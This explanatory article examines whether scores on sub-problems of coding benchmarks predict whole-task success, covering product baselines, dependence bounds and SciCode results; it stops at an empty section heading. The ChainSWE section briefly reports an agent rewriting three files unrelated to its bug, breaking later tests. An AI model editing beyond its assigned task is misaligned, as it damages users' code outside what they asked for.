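# Does success on sub-problems predict success on whole coding tasks?

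## What do benchmarks that split a coding task into parts measure?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI model writes software. Each task comes with instructions and an automated way to check the result. Some benchmarks also divide a large task into smaller problems and give one score for the pieces and another for the whole. The score for the pieces is usually higher. How well it predicts the score for the whole depends on where the pieces come from, what the model can see while it works on them, and what counts as finishing the whole task.

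### Tasks, tests and gold solutions

A benchmark may test a language model that answers once, or an agent, which is a language model inside a software loop that lets it open files, run programs and correct its own work. In both cases the grader usually runs the code instead of reading it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. These are short checks that call a function with known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. On three of the problems, an early model, Codex-12B, had chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 of passing on the first try. An average over a benchmark therefore combines tasks that a model solves almost every time with others that it almost always fails.

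The usual average is pass@1, which *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of problems solved on the first attempt. But one attempt by an agent can be long. In the paper's experiment, agents wrote mathematical proofs that programs were correct, and an agent could submit a proof for official checking up to 40 times before its attempt ended. Pass@1 for such an agent measures something different from pass@1 for a single written answer, even on the same tasks.

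Larger tasks come from real software projects. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the model receives a user's description of a problem and a snapshot of the project's code, and it writes a patch, or set of edits. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), tests that failed before the patch must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The human programmers' own fix is called the gold patch. It is an example of a gold solution, which is a correct answer that the benchmark's makers already have. A gold solution proves that the task can be solved, and in a benchmark with parts it can also replace the model's own work on earlier parts.

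Tests and gold solutions are both open to question. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports that four active maintainers of three open-source projects would not have merged many of the patches that the automatic grader had marked correct (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for certain tasks, every frontier model tested could reproduce the gold patch or details of the problem statement word for word. Memorization is a particular problem for part scores, because a composite task built from public problems may combine parts that the model remembers in a way it has never seen. The part scores would then overstate how well the model can do the whole task.

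### Four ways to get parts and wholes

Suppose a courier firm wants a program that quotes a price for a delivery. The program has three functions. `route_length` adds up the legs of a route and returns the distance in metres. `travel_time` takes a distance and an average speed and returns hours. `price` multiplies the hours by the driver's hourly rate. Each function is a sub-problem, or part, with its own tests, and the whole program is the composite task.

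One way to create the parts is to have an expert split a program that already works. For *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), scientists split scripts from their own research into 80 main problems and 338 sub-problems. Each sub-problem is one function, and the model must write the functions and then integrate them. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides 57 programs that reconstruct images from scientific measurements into the same four stages, from cleaning the data to displaying the picture. In this design, the parts are made to fit together, and someone has already decided what passes between them.

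Other benchmarks join existing small problems. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) links two problems when they can interact, for instance when the known fixes for two bugs change the same file, or when one function returns the type of data that another accepts. It then automatically follows the links to assemble tasks of any chosen chain length, which is the number of parts in one composite task. It keeps a task only if every part is still unsolved in the combined program and a joint reference solution passes. With this method, `travel_time` and `price` might come from two programmers with no connection to each other. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) joins real bugs from one project's history in the order in which the maintainers fixed them.

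The parts can also be stages of the work instead of pieces of the program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 competition problems. For each one, the model must write a specification (a formal statement of what the program has to do), the code, and a machine-checkable proof that the code meets the specification. For the courier firm, these would be a formal definition of a correct quote, the program, and a proof that the program meets that definition. An average score across the three stages is not very informative, because a model can be excellent at one and hopeless at another.

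In benchmarks for agents, the parts are sections of one long job. If the firm asked an agent to log in to a map service, fetch the route, compute the quote and file it in the customer's record, a benchmark could place a checkpoint after each step. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) builds such jobs one step at a time, up to 20 dependent steps in a simulated company system, then cuts them at every length to produce 241 single-step tasks and 226 chains.

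### Scoring the parts

Suppose a model now writes all three courier functions. Its `route_length` returns metres, as the tests for that function require. Its `travel_time` takes kilometres and also passes, because its tests pair distances such as 30 with speeds such as 60 and check for a result of half an hour. Its `price` is correct. The model then connects the three functions without dividing by 1,000. For a 30-kilometre delivery at 60 kilometres an hour, with a driver who earns $40 an hour, the program computes 500 hours instead of half an hour and quotes $20,000 instead of $20.

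This is a composition failure, in which the model fails the composite task although it solves each part when given that part alone. Similar failures occur in real tasks. One task in Imaging-101 is to reconstruct a hidden scene from light that has bounced off a wall. The sensor records intensity, but the standard algorithm needs amplitude, so the program must correct the data for distance and take a square root before applying the algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that none of seven models included both operations in its plan. A program that omits them runs without an error message but produces a plausible picture that is wrong.

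Whether a part score can reflect this kind of problem depends on what surrounds the part during the test. The isolated score is the success rate on a part given to the model alone, as its own task. CodeWalk's tasks of chain length one measure this. The isolated score for `travel_time` does not reflect the unit problem, because no other function is present.

The gold-prefix score is the success rate on a part when the model receives correct solutions to all earlier parts. These solutions give the model information as well as correct code to build on. For example, a model writing `travel_time` can see from the gold `route_length` that distances are in metres. Tian and colleagues point out that earlier solutions also act as worked examples. VeriContest's proof score is a gold-prefix score, since the model gets a correct specification and correct code and has only to write the proof. The distinction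 between gold-prefix and isolated scores is not always clear. In APIFlow-Bench, each single-step task stands alone but was designed against the state left by a successful run of the earlier steps.

The carried-over score is the success rate on a part when the model must build on its own earlier solutions, right or wrong. If the model's `route_length` drops the last leg of every route, a correct `travel_time` that builds on it will fail tests that start from a route. SciCode's standard sub-problem score is a carried-over score.

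ChainSWE measures the gold-prefix and carried-over scores on the same bugs. Jin and colleagues apply the human fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent starts for the gold-prefix score, and leave the agent's own earlier patches in place for the carried-over score. Averaged over seven models and three set-ups, agents resolved 58.9% of bugs with the human fixes and 36.5% with their own patches. One agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug it was fixing. A later bug was in two of those files, and all eight of that bug's tests failed.

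### Scoring the whole

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a composite task counts as solved only if every required check passes. SWE-bench is scored this way, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a single failed test puts a partial fix in the same category as no valid patch. SciCode requires every sub-problem and the integrated solution to be correct, so the $20,000 quote would fail there despite three good functions.

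Outcome grading checks only the final result. Imaging-101 accepts a reconstruction, whatever method produced it, if its similarity to the true image is at least 0.9 times the reference program's and its error is at most 1.1 times the reference program's. This rule can pass a program with a faulty part. For example, if the model's `route_length` returns kilometres by mistake, it fails its own tests, but if `travel_time` also expects kilometres, the firm still gets the correct $20 quote. APIFlow-Bench combines outcome grading with checks on some intermediate steps. A run must produce the right final answer, leave the system in the right final state, and pass the earlier checks that later steps depend on. The remaining checkpoints are used only for diagnosis.

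Partial credit gives a share of the marks for the parts that pass. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scores each task as a weighted average over its subtasks, with extra weight on the final goal where the makers think it necessary. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) scores the same finished code in two ways. The first score is the fraction of requirement groups that pass. The second is a point given only if all the groups and the project's baseline tests pass.

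The choice of scoring rule can change the result greatly. *FACET* (2026) analyses agent runs on command-line tasks, in which 89.40% of individual checks passed but only 20.94% of runs passed all their checks. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 47 browser games. The best average share of behavioural checks passed was 93.2%, and the best rate of complete success was 55.3%, or 26 games. Some of that gap may arise because the average excludes games that never got through the evaluation, while the success rate counts them as failures.

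### What it means for a part score to "predict"

The claim that scores on parts of a coding task predict success on the whole task can mean four things, and most studies address only one of them.

The claim that success on parts predicts success on the whole can be about level, meaning how high the whole-task score will be for a given part score. The prediction depends a good deal on which part score is used. In ChainSWE, the share of bugs resolved fell by more than a third when agents had to build on their own work, but the share of chains with every bug resolved fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. Arithmetic probably explains much of this mismatch, because a chain fails at its first unresolved bug and later failures lower the part score without changing the chain's result.

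The claim that part scores predict whole-task scores can also be about order, meaning that the model with the better part score will have the better whole-task score. Part scores can rank models correctly even when they are far from the whole-task scores, but they can also get the ranking wrong. In Imaging-101, GLM-5 got all the tested functions right in only one of 57 tasks, which tied it for last among seven models, but it came fourth on complete reconstructions with seven successes. DeepSeek-V3 got every function right in nine tasks and had six successes. The counts are small, and the two models' whole-task scores differ by only one task, so this result is a reason for caution more than firm evidence that part scores misrank models.

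Anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a job needs to know which tasks it will solve. Chen and colleagues compared Claude-4.6-Opus's results on individual functions with its results on whole tasks. The model got every function right in 13 tasks and completed 6 of those (46%) from start to finish. It completed 11 of the other 44 (25%). It was more likely to complete a task when it had got every function right, but in 11 of the 17 tasks it completed, at least one function had failed its test. The two scores come from separate attempts, and when attempting the whole task, the model could see error messages and poor image scores and revise its program.

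The same table contains seven composition failures, but they are less clear examples than the courier's, because the model received a correct plan for the function tests but not for the complete task. In five of the seven, experts had judged the model's own plan to be wrong. That leaves two of the 57 tasks in which the plan and functions were both right but the whole still failed. The benchmark's makers attribute these failures to errors in fitting the pieces together, such as mismatched data shapes and variable names.

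The last question is whether improving a model's success on the parts also improves its success on the whole. Raising the success rate on `price` from 90% to 99% will add few correct quotes if confusion over units makes most quotes wrong. Comparing different models cannot answer this question, because they differ in much besides their part scores. It requires an intervention, such as the one by Fang and colleagues, who trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, only on single problems and then tested it on joined ones.

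## What whole-task success rate does a part score imply?

Suppose a model gets each of the courier firm's three functions right 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, it will get the whole program right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Without that assumption, the success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90% if the three scores come from attempts at the whole program, or from 0% to 100% if they come from separate tests of each function.

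### The exact rule and the approximation

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the program succeeds only if every function does. In 100 attempts at the whole program, a model might get `route_length` right in 90, `travel_time` right in 72 of those 90, and `price` right in 63 of those 72. The program then works in 63 of the 100 attempts. Multiplying the three fractions gives the same result: 90/100 × 72/90 × 63/72 = 63/100.

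For a task with n parts, the rule is:

P(whole) = P(part 1) × P(part 2, given part 1) × … × P(part n, given parts 1 to n − 1)

P stands for probability, and "given part 1" means counting only the attempts in which part 1 succeeded. This formula is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact however strongly the parts depend on one another, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

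Replacing these conditional rates with isolated scores makes the result an approximation. An isolated score includes attempts in which an earlier part failed, which the conditional rate leaves out, and it is measured outside the whole program. In the example above, the conditional rate for `travel_time` is 72 out of 90, or 80%, but its isolated score could be 95% or 60% without contradicting those counts.

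Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give a poor estimate of the whole-task rate when the steps' outcomes depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step agent whose success depends on a single coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, and so does the whole task. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the whole task never succeeds. Multiplying the two rates gives one quarter in both cases.

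A gold-prefix score is closer to the conditional rate, because the model starts from correct earlier work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measures success this way on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It estimates the per-step success rate from a random sample of steps, giving the model the inputs it would have if every previous step had been correct. The per-step error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

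For code, the gold-prefix score matches the conditional rate less closely, because a model's own correct `route_length` may differ from the gold version in ways that affect the next function. Selection also tends to make the gold-prefix score lower than the conditional rate. A model that has just written several correct functions is probably working on one of the easier tasks, while the gold-prefix score covers the hard tasks too.

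### The product baseline

If the parts succeed independently and each has the same success rate p, every conditional rate equals p and the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. This is the simplest form of the product baseline. If the rates differ, the baseline is the product of the separate rates. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) formally states the conditions that each step fails independently with probability ε and that the answer is right if and only if every step is right. It also derives an upper limit on the success rate, e^(−εn). With a 2% failure rate and 50 parts, the limit is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the exact figure is 36%.

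| Part success rate | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts | Chain length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69.0 |

The last column gives the value of n at which pⁿ = 0.5, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version, ln(s)/ln(p), for any target success rate s. It assumes that accuracy per step is independent and constant, and that the model never corrects a mistake. A model with a part success rate of 0.99 can manage 69 parts before its chance of success falls to 50%, but only about 10 before it falls to 90%.

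Small changes in p have large effects on long tasks. A 1% relative increase in p multiplies pⁿ by 1.01ⁿ, which is a relative gain of about n% in the whole-task rate. For 20 parts, increasing p from 0.90 to 0.909 raises the whole-task rate from 12.2% to 14.8%, a relative gain of 22%. This is slightly more than 20% because the gains compound.

The effect is largest near the top of the scale. Raising the part score from 0.99 to 0.995 halves the failure rate per part and so doubles the half-success length, from 69 parts to 138, though the gain looks trivial in a table of part scores. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

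Measurement error in p grows in the same way. If a benchmark can only narrow p to between 0.87 and 0.93, the product baseline for 20 parts ranges from 6% to 23%. A part score that is good enough for comparing two models may therefore be far too imprecise to forecast success on a long task.

Adding a requirement to the same output can never raise an all-or-nothing score, whether or not the failures are independent, so a falling success rate does not by itself show that part rates multiply. *SWE-IF* (2025), a coding benchmark that also scores whether a model follows several instructions at once, reports that most advanced models score below 50% with three or more instructions, and attributes the drop to multiplication. That may be right, since even the best models score below 90% on one instruction. Testing this explanation requires comparing the observed rate with the product of the rates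 for the individual instructions.

### Limits that hold without independence

If the part scores and the whole-task score come from the same runs, they limit each other even when we don't know how the parts' failures are related. Suppose a task succeeds only when all five of its parts do, and each part fails in 10 of 100 runs. The whole task succeeds 50% of the time if no two parts fail in the same run, and 90% of the time if all five fail in the same ten runs. If the parts fail independently, it succeeds 59% of the time, which is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top.

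The whole-task success rate can be no higher than the lowest part score, because every run that completes the whole task also succeeds on that part. For a task with n parts, the rate can be no lower than the sum of the part scores minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative. The lower limit holds because the share of runs with at least one failed part cannot exceed the sum of the parts' failure rates.

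These limits become less useful as the number of parts grows. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj note in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) that the lower limit is zero whenever the average success rate across a task's n parts is below 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 90% for ten parts and 95% for 20. A 20-part task with a 90% success rate on each part could therefore have a whole-task rate anywhere from 0% to 90%.

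Data on how parts succeed or fail together can narrow the range. On a four-stage task, Bhardwaj and colleagues increased the number of such measurements from ten to fourteen, which shrank the range by 85.7% and raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%. A benchmark that releases the pass or fail result of every part in every run is therefore much more informative than one that releases only averages.

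For two parts, Lin and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of dependence:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between success on one part and success on the other. If each part has a success rate of 0.9, the formula reduces to 0.81 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.5 raises the whole-task success rate from 81% to 85.5%, and a perfect correlation raises it to 90%.

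Positive correlation between step failures raises the whole-task success rate because it gathers the same expected number of failures into fewer runs, and a second failure doesn't matter in a run that has already failed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves a version of this for any number of steps. If the failures are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence, the whole task succeeds at least as often as the product baseline predicts.

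When a task needs every component to succeed, correlated failures raise its success rate above the product of the components' success rates. They are a danger in a system with backups, which fails only when every component fails at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one model work in sequence and found that both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. That overlap would make one copy a poor backup for the other, but it raises the success rate on a task that needs both.

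Positively correlated errors raise success on a long task above the product baseline. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, wrongly concludes that they lower it. Positive correlation does make the number of failed steps vary more from run to run, but with the average number of failures fixed, more runs with many failures allow more runs with none. For example, if two steps each succeed in 90% of runs and always succeed or fail together, both succeed in 90% of runs, which is above the product baseline of 81%.

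Even a weak correlation can matter over a long chain of parts. Lin and colleagues use the correlation between success on one part and success on all the earlier parts together. Suppose this correlation is 0.1 and each part has an overall success rate of 90%. The second part's success rate is then 91% when the first part is correct. For a part that follows a sequence with only a 35% chance of being entirely correct, the success rate is 94% when that whole sequence is correct. Both rates would be 90% in the product baseline.

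### Unequal difficulty

A common reason for positive correlation between parts is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a 100% success rate on every part, and half are hard, with a 60% rate. The average part score is 80%. If every task has five parts, the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones succeed 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time, so the average whole-task rate is 54%. Applying the product baseline to the average part score gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

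Difficulty usually varies more smoothly. Statisticians often use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe a rate that differs between cases. Under Beta(4,1), which has density 4p³ at p, the mean part rate is 80%, about a third of tasks have part rates above 90%, and about 6% have rates below 50%. The average of p⁵ over this curve is the integral of 4p³ × p⁵ from 0 to 1, which is 4/9. All five parts therefore succeed together 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the product baseline.

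The gap widens as the number of parts grows. For n parts, the average whole-task success rate under Beta(4,1) is 4/(4 + n), which falls much more slowly than 0.8ⁿ. At 20 parts it is 17%, compared with 1% for the product baseline. In this example, parts of the same task don't influence each other, but success on one part suggests that the task is easy, which alone gives any two parts a correlation of about 0.17 across the whole set of tasks.

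For two parts, the correction is the variance of p between tasks, because the average of p² equals the square of the average p plus that variance. *The Retry Tax* (2026) finds that the same variance affects the success rate when an agent gets a second attempt at a failed task. If every task has a 50% success rate, the agent completes 75% of tasks within two attempts. If the average is 50% but the rates vary, it completes fewer, because the second attempts go mostly to the hard tasks.

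A single average does not show this spread. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a 20% success rate on three quarters of its tasks and 80% on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row on a randomly chosen task is 19%, whereas squaring the average gives 12%.

Estimating the spread requires repeated attempts. With few attempts per task, luck makes the observed rates differ even if the true rates are identical, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. In the extreme case, each task gets one attempt at one part, so its observed rate is either 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 80% everywhere, averaging the fifth powers of these observed rates gives 80%, but the correct answer is 33%.

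Differences between the parts of one task have the opposite effect: they always lower the whole-task success rate below pⁿ, because a product with a fixed average factor is largest when all its factors are equal. Suppose every task has four parts with a success rate of 95% and one with a rate of 20%. The average is still 80%, but the product is only 16%. In the courier program, high scores on `route_length` and `price` can't make up for a `travel_time` that usually fails.

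The table gives the whole-task success rate for several five-part benchmarks. All have an average part score of 80%, and parts are independent within a task.

| Where the 80% average comes from | Whole-task success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% of tasks have a part rate of 100%, the rest 0% | 80% |
| Half of the tasks have a part rate of 100%, half 60% | 54% |
| Part rates vary between tasks as Beta(4,1) | 44% |
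| Every part of every task has a rate of 80% | 33% |
| Every task has four parts at 95% and one at 20% | 16% |
| Every task has four parts at 100% and one at 0% | 0% |

Differences in task length cause a similar problem. Suppose every part has a success rate of 90%, half of the tasks have two parts and half have 18. The short tasks succeed 81% of the time and the long ones 15%, so the average success rate is 48%. Using the average length of ten parts would instead give 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The right method is to compute the product for each task and then average the products.

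Using one overall success rate instead of separate rates can change the forecast substantially. In APIFlow-Bench, the overall success rate on single-step tasks is 92.9%, which implies 23% for chains of 20 steps (0.929²⁰). Wan and colleagues instead multiplied the rates separately for each model and each simulated company system, and got 41.4%. Some of the difference may arise because the 41.4% covers only nine of the systems. The observed rate was 74.4%, higher than either forecast.

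### Part scores from separate runs

Dependence between parts and unequal difficulty can move the whole-task success rate far from the product of the part scores, but part scores from the same runs still limit how high or low it can be. Scores from parts tested in isolation don't provide these limits, because a model's success rate on a part can change when that part belongs to a larger task.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) separated the two problems in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models up to ten instructions for a piece of writing, or up to six style rules for a short Python program, and checked each requirement automatically. The parts here are requirements on a single output, not separate functions, but the arithmetic is the same. They first forecast how often a model would follow every instruction by multiplying its success rates on each instruction given alone. These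 forecasts were wrong by an average of 15 to 34 percentage points, depending on the test. The average error fell to 1 to 5 points when they instead multiplied the success rates for each instruction measured with all the instructions given together.

Multiplication was therefore a good approximation in these tests, and the isolated scores caused most of the error. The more accurate method is not a practical forecast, however, because it needs results from the full set of instructions. Errors in percentage points also tend to be small when success rates are close to zero.

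One reason for the difference is interference, where work on one part makes another part harder. Harada and colleagues found that when the only style rule was a maximum line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules present, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore could not have followed all six rules more than 2% of the time, however well it did on the other five, so a high score on a part tested alone may guarantee little about the whole task. These models are from 2024, and the size of the drop may be different for newer ones.

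Length can also lower the conditional rates. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total, and replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start. When the researchers put errors into the earlier answers, accuracy fell further, except in recent models that reason before answering.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that does worse on later parts even when its earlier work is correct is less likely to complete the whole task. If it does worse only after making an error, the whole-task success rate is unaffected because the run has already failed. The decline then lowers only the part score measured with earlier work carried over, as in ChainSWE.

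Untested interfaces also lower the whole-task success rate. If the courier's three functions each scored 100% in isolation, the limits above would put the whole program at exactly 100%, yet it quotes $20,000 because of the confusion between metres and kilometres. If five functions each succeed 90% of the time and the model connects them correctly 80% of the time, the whole program succeeds 47% of the time, assuming independence, compared with 59% if the connections were always correct. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measures separate success rates for splitting a problem, solving the pieces and merging the answers.

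Recovery, by contrast, can raise whole-task success above the product baseline, which treats any failed part as fatal. An agent that runs its program may notice an absurd price and fix the units. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tell the model in the merging prompt that it may correct mistakes in the partial answers, but they also report that such mistakes often carry over into the merged answer.

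In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much recovery from errors could matter. In their model, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of ending up beyond repair. Without recovery, the chance that a run is clean after 100 steps is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that chance is about 60%. The rates are invented, but the example shows why a low product baseline does not rule out reliable work on long tasks.

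A model can also reach the right result by structuring the program differently. It might write the courier program as one function with no separate `travel_time`, so a poor isolated score on that function would be weak evidence about whether the model gets the quote right. Outcome grading allows this, which helps explain why Claude-4.6-Opus could complete Imaging-101 tasks after failing tests of individual functions. Code for the other parts can also help, just as gold solutions do.

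Finally, the grader may skip some parts. If a task has 20 independent parts, each with a 95% success rate, but the final result depends on only five, the implied whole-task success rate is 0.95⁵ = 77%, not 0.95²⁰ = 36%. Wan and colleagues give selective grading as one likely reason their long chains succeed more often than the product baseline predicts. The other is that a model that handles the early steps in a given system tends to handle the later ones too.

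Effects that raise whole-task success above the product baseline can also cancel those that lower it. On two-step chains, Wan and colleagues' predicted and observed average success rates are both about 84%, differing by only 0.1 percentage points, but the predictions are much too high for some systems and much too low for others. A match with the product baseline is therefore weak evidence that the parts are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem.

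## What do SciCode's sub-problem and main-problem scores show?

Models score much lower on SciCode's main problems than on its sub-problems, but faulty tests and unclear instructions account for a large part of the gap. In 2024, Tian and colleagues found that the best model solved 35.4% of the sub-problems and 12.3% of the main problems when given the relevant scientific background. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCode-Verified* that by mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2% on the sub-problems and 23.4% on the main problems. After they repaired the benchmark, the same model scored 98.3% and 92.2%.

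### One problem in three parts

SciCode's problems come from 16 subfields, including optics, ecology and quantum chemistry. The median main problem has 3 sub-problems, and the largest has 15. Tian and colleagues set aside 15 main problems for development and test models on the other 65, which contain 288 of the 338 sub-problems.

A tester can make the task easier by giving the model scientists' explanations of the theory and formulas behind each part, or by replacing the model's own earlier functions with gold solutions. The standard set-up does neither, because Tian and colleagues consider that closest to how scientists would use a model.

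One of the main problems concerns Haldane's theory of electrons in a honeycomb lattice. For each choice of physical settings, the theory gives a Chern number, a whole number that describes how the electrons' quantum states twist as their momentum changes. The AI model has to write a program that produces a table of Chern numbers for many combinations of two settings, an energy and a phase. The problem has three parts:

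- `calc_hamiltonian` takes an electron's momentum and the settings, and returns a 2×2 matrix that determines the electron's possible states.
- `compute_chern_number` lays a grid over all the momenta, uses the matrix to find the state at each point, and adds up the twists between neighbouring points.
- `compute_chern_number_grid` repeats that calculation for every combination of the two settings and returns the table.

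Suppose the AI model gets one sign wrong in `calc_hamiltonian`, which has the same effect as reversing the phase. Every Chern number changes sign. The resulting table still looks plausible, but it contradicts a known result that Tian and colleagues use as a test: when the energy setting is zero, the Chern number is 1 for positive phases and −1 for negative ones. The other two functions give wrong answers even if their code is correct, although they would pass with a gold `calc_hamiltonian`. This error could therefore lower the carried-over score to zero out of three while the gold-prefix score stayed at two out of three.

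The last function, `compute_chern_number_grid`, has the same inputs and outputs as the main problem, so it is also the integrated solution. A model that can't combine the parts will fail the last part as well as the whole. The gap between SciCode's two scores is therefore weak evidence of composition failure, in which every part succeeds alone but the whole fails. The gap mostly measures how often at least one part fails.

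### The 2024 scores

Tian and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives each model's sub-problem score and the number of main problems it solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Sub-problems, standard | Main problems of 65, standard | Sub-problems, with background | Main problems of 65, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 3 | 35.4% | 8 |
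| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 1 | 35.4% | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 1 | 33.7% | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.9% | 1 | 30.6% | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21.5% | 1 | 26.7% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 21.2% | 2 | 27.1% | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.0% | 1 | 25.7% | 3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.0% | 1 | 22.2% | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 16.3% | 0 | 20.8% | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 14.6% | 0 | 20.8% | 1 |

Each main problem is worth 1.54 percentage points, so small differences in the percentages mean very little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three problems, or 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 12.7%. GPT-4o solved one, or 1.5%, with an interval of 0.3% to 8.2%. The sub-problem scores are more precise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 26.0% has an interval of about 21% to 31% if the 288 results are independent, but the true interval is probably wider because sub-problems of the same main problem tend to succeed or fail together.

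In the standard set-up, DeepSeek-Coder-v2 scores lower than GPT-4o on sub-problems (21.2% against 25.0%) but higher on main problems (3.1% against 1.5%). The main-problem lead is a single problem and could easily be chance. When the models are given background, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tie on sub-problems at 35.4%, but Claude solves eight main problems (12.3%) and GPT-4o solves six (9.2%).

This second result is weak evidence that Claude is better than GPT-4o. Only problems that one model solved and the other didn't can help show which is better. The evidence for Claude is strongest if it solved all six of the problems GPT-4o solved, plus two more. But if the models were equally good, either one would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two problems, so the same model would solve both half the time.

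In the standard set-up, the largest difference between any two models is three main problems solved to none. If two models were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. The standard results therefore can't establish that any of these models is better than another at main problems. The results with background can, at least for the highest and lowest scorers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight problems and Llama-3-70B solved one. A difference that large between equally good models would occur by chance less than 4% of the time, whether or not Llama's one problem was among Claude's eight.

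The two scores still rank the models in a broadly similar order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.69 in the standard set-up and 0.96 with background. The standard figure is probably lower because six of the ten models tie, each solving one main problem. With background, most models solve more than one, so differences in ability show up in their scores. Both correlations are rough estimates because they are based on only ten models.

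Background also has a proportionally larger effect on main problems than on sub-problems. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 102 sub-problems instead of 75, an increase of 36%, and eight main problems instead of three. All-or-nothing scoring should produce this pattern, because a main problem counts as solved only if every part is, so gains in the success rate on each part multiply.

### Gold solutions to earlier parts

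Tian and colleagues also measured a gold-prefix score for three models, which were not given scientific background. They grouped the results by how many earlier parts the model was shown with gold solutions. Success generally rose with that number, with an exception at seven earlier parts and a decline beyond nine. They suggest the decline beyond nine may come from difficulty handling long prompts.

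The rise is hard to interpret because the groups draw on different sets of problems. A part with seven earlier parts can only come from a problem with at least eight, and half of SciCode's problems have three or fewer. The results for parts with many earlier solutions therefore come from a few long problems, and one or two hard parts among them could cause a dip. Later parts may also be easier. In the Haldane problem, `calc_hamiltonian` requires knowledge of physics, while `compute_chern_number_grid` needs little more than two loops.

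To measure how much a model's own mistakes lower its scores, researchers have to compare gold-prefix and carried-over scores on the same parts, as Jin and colleagues did for bug fixes in ChainSWE. Tian and colleagues' grouping instead shows whether models do better on later parts than on earlier ones when all the preceding work is correct.

If they do, multiplying the average part score will underestimate whole-task success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's standard score of 26.0% implies a 1.8% success rate on a three-part problem if the parts are independent, compared with the 4.6% observed across all the main problems. But short problems could also explain the difference, because the part score and whole score are the same when a problem has only one part. The released dataset for Hu, Huang and colleagues' corrected benchmark, *SciCode Verified* (2026), includes a main problem with exactly the same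 description as its first sub-problem, which is to write a function for Lanczos iteration, a method for simplifying a matrix.

### Scores published since 2024

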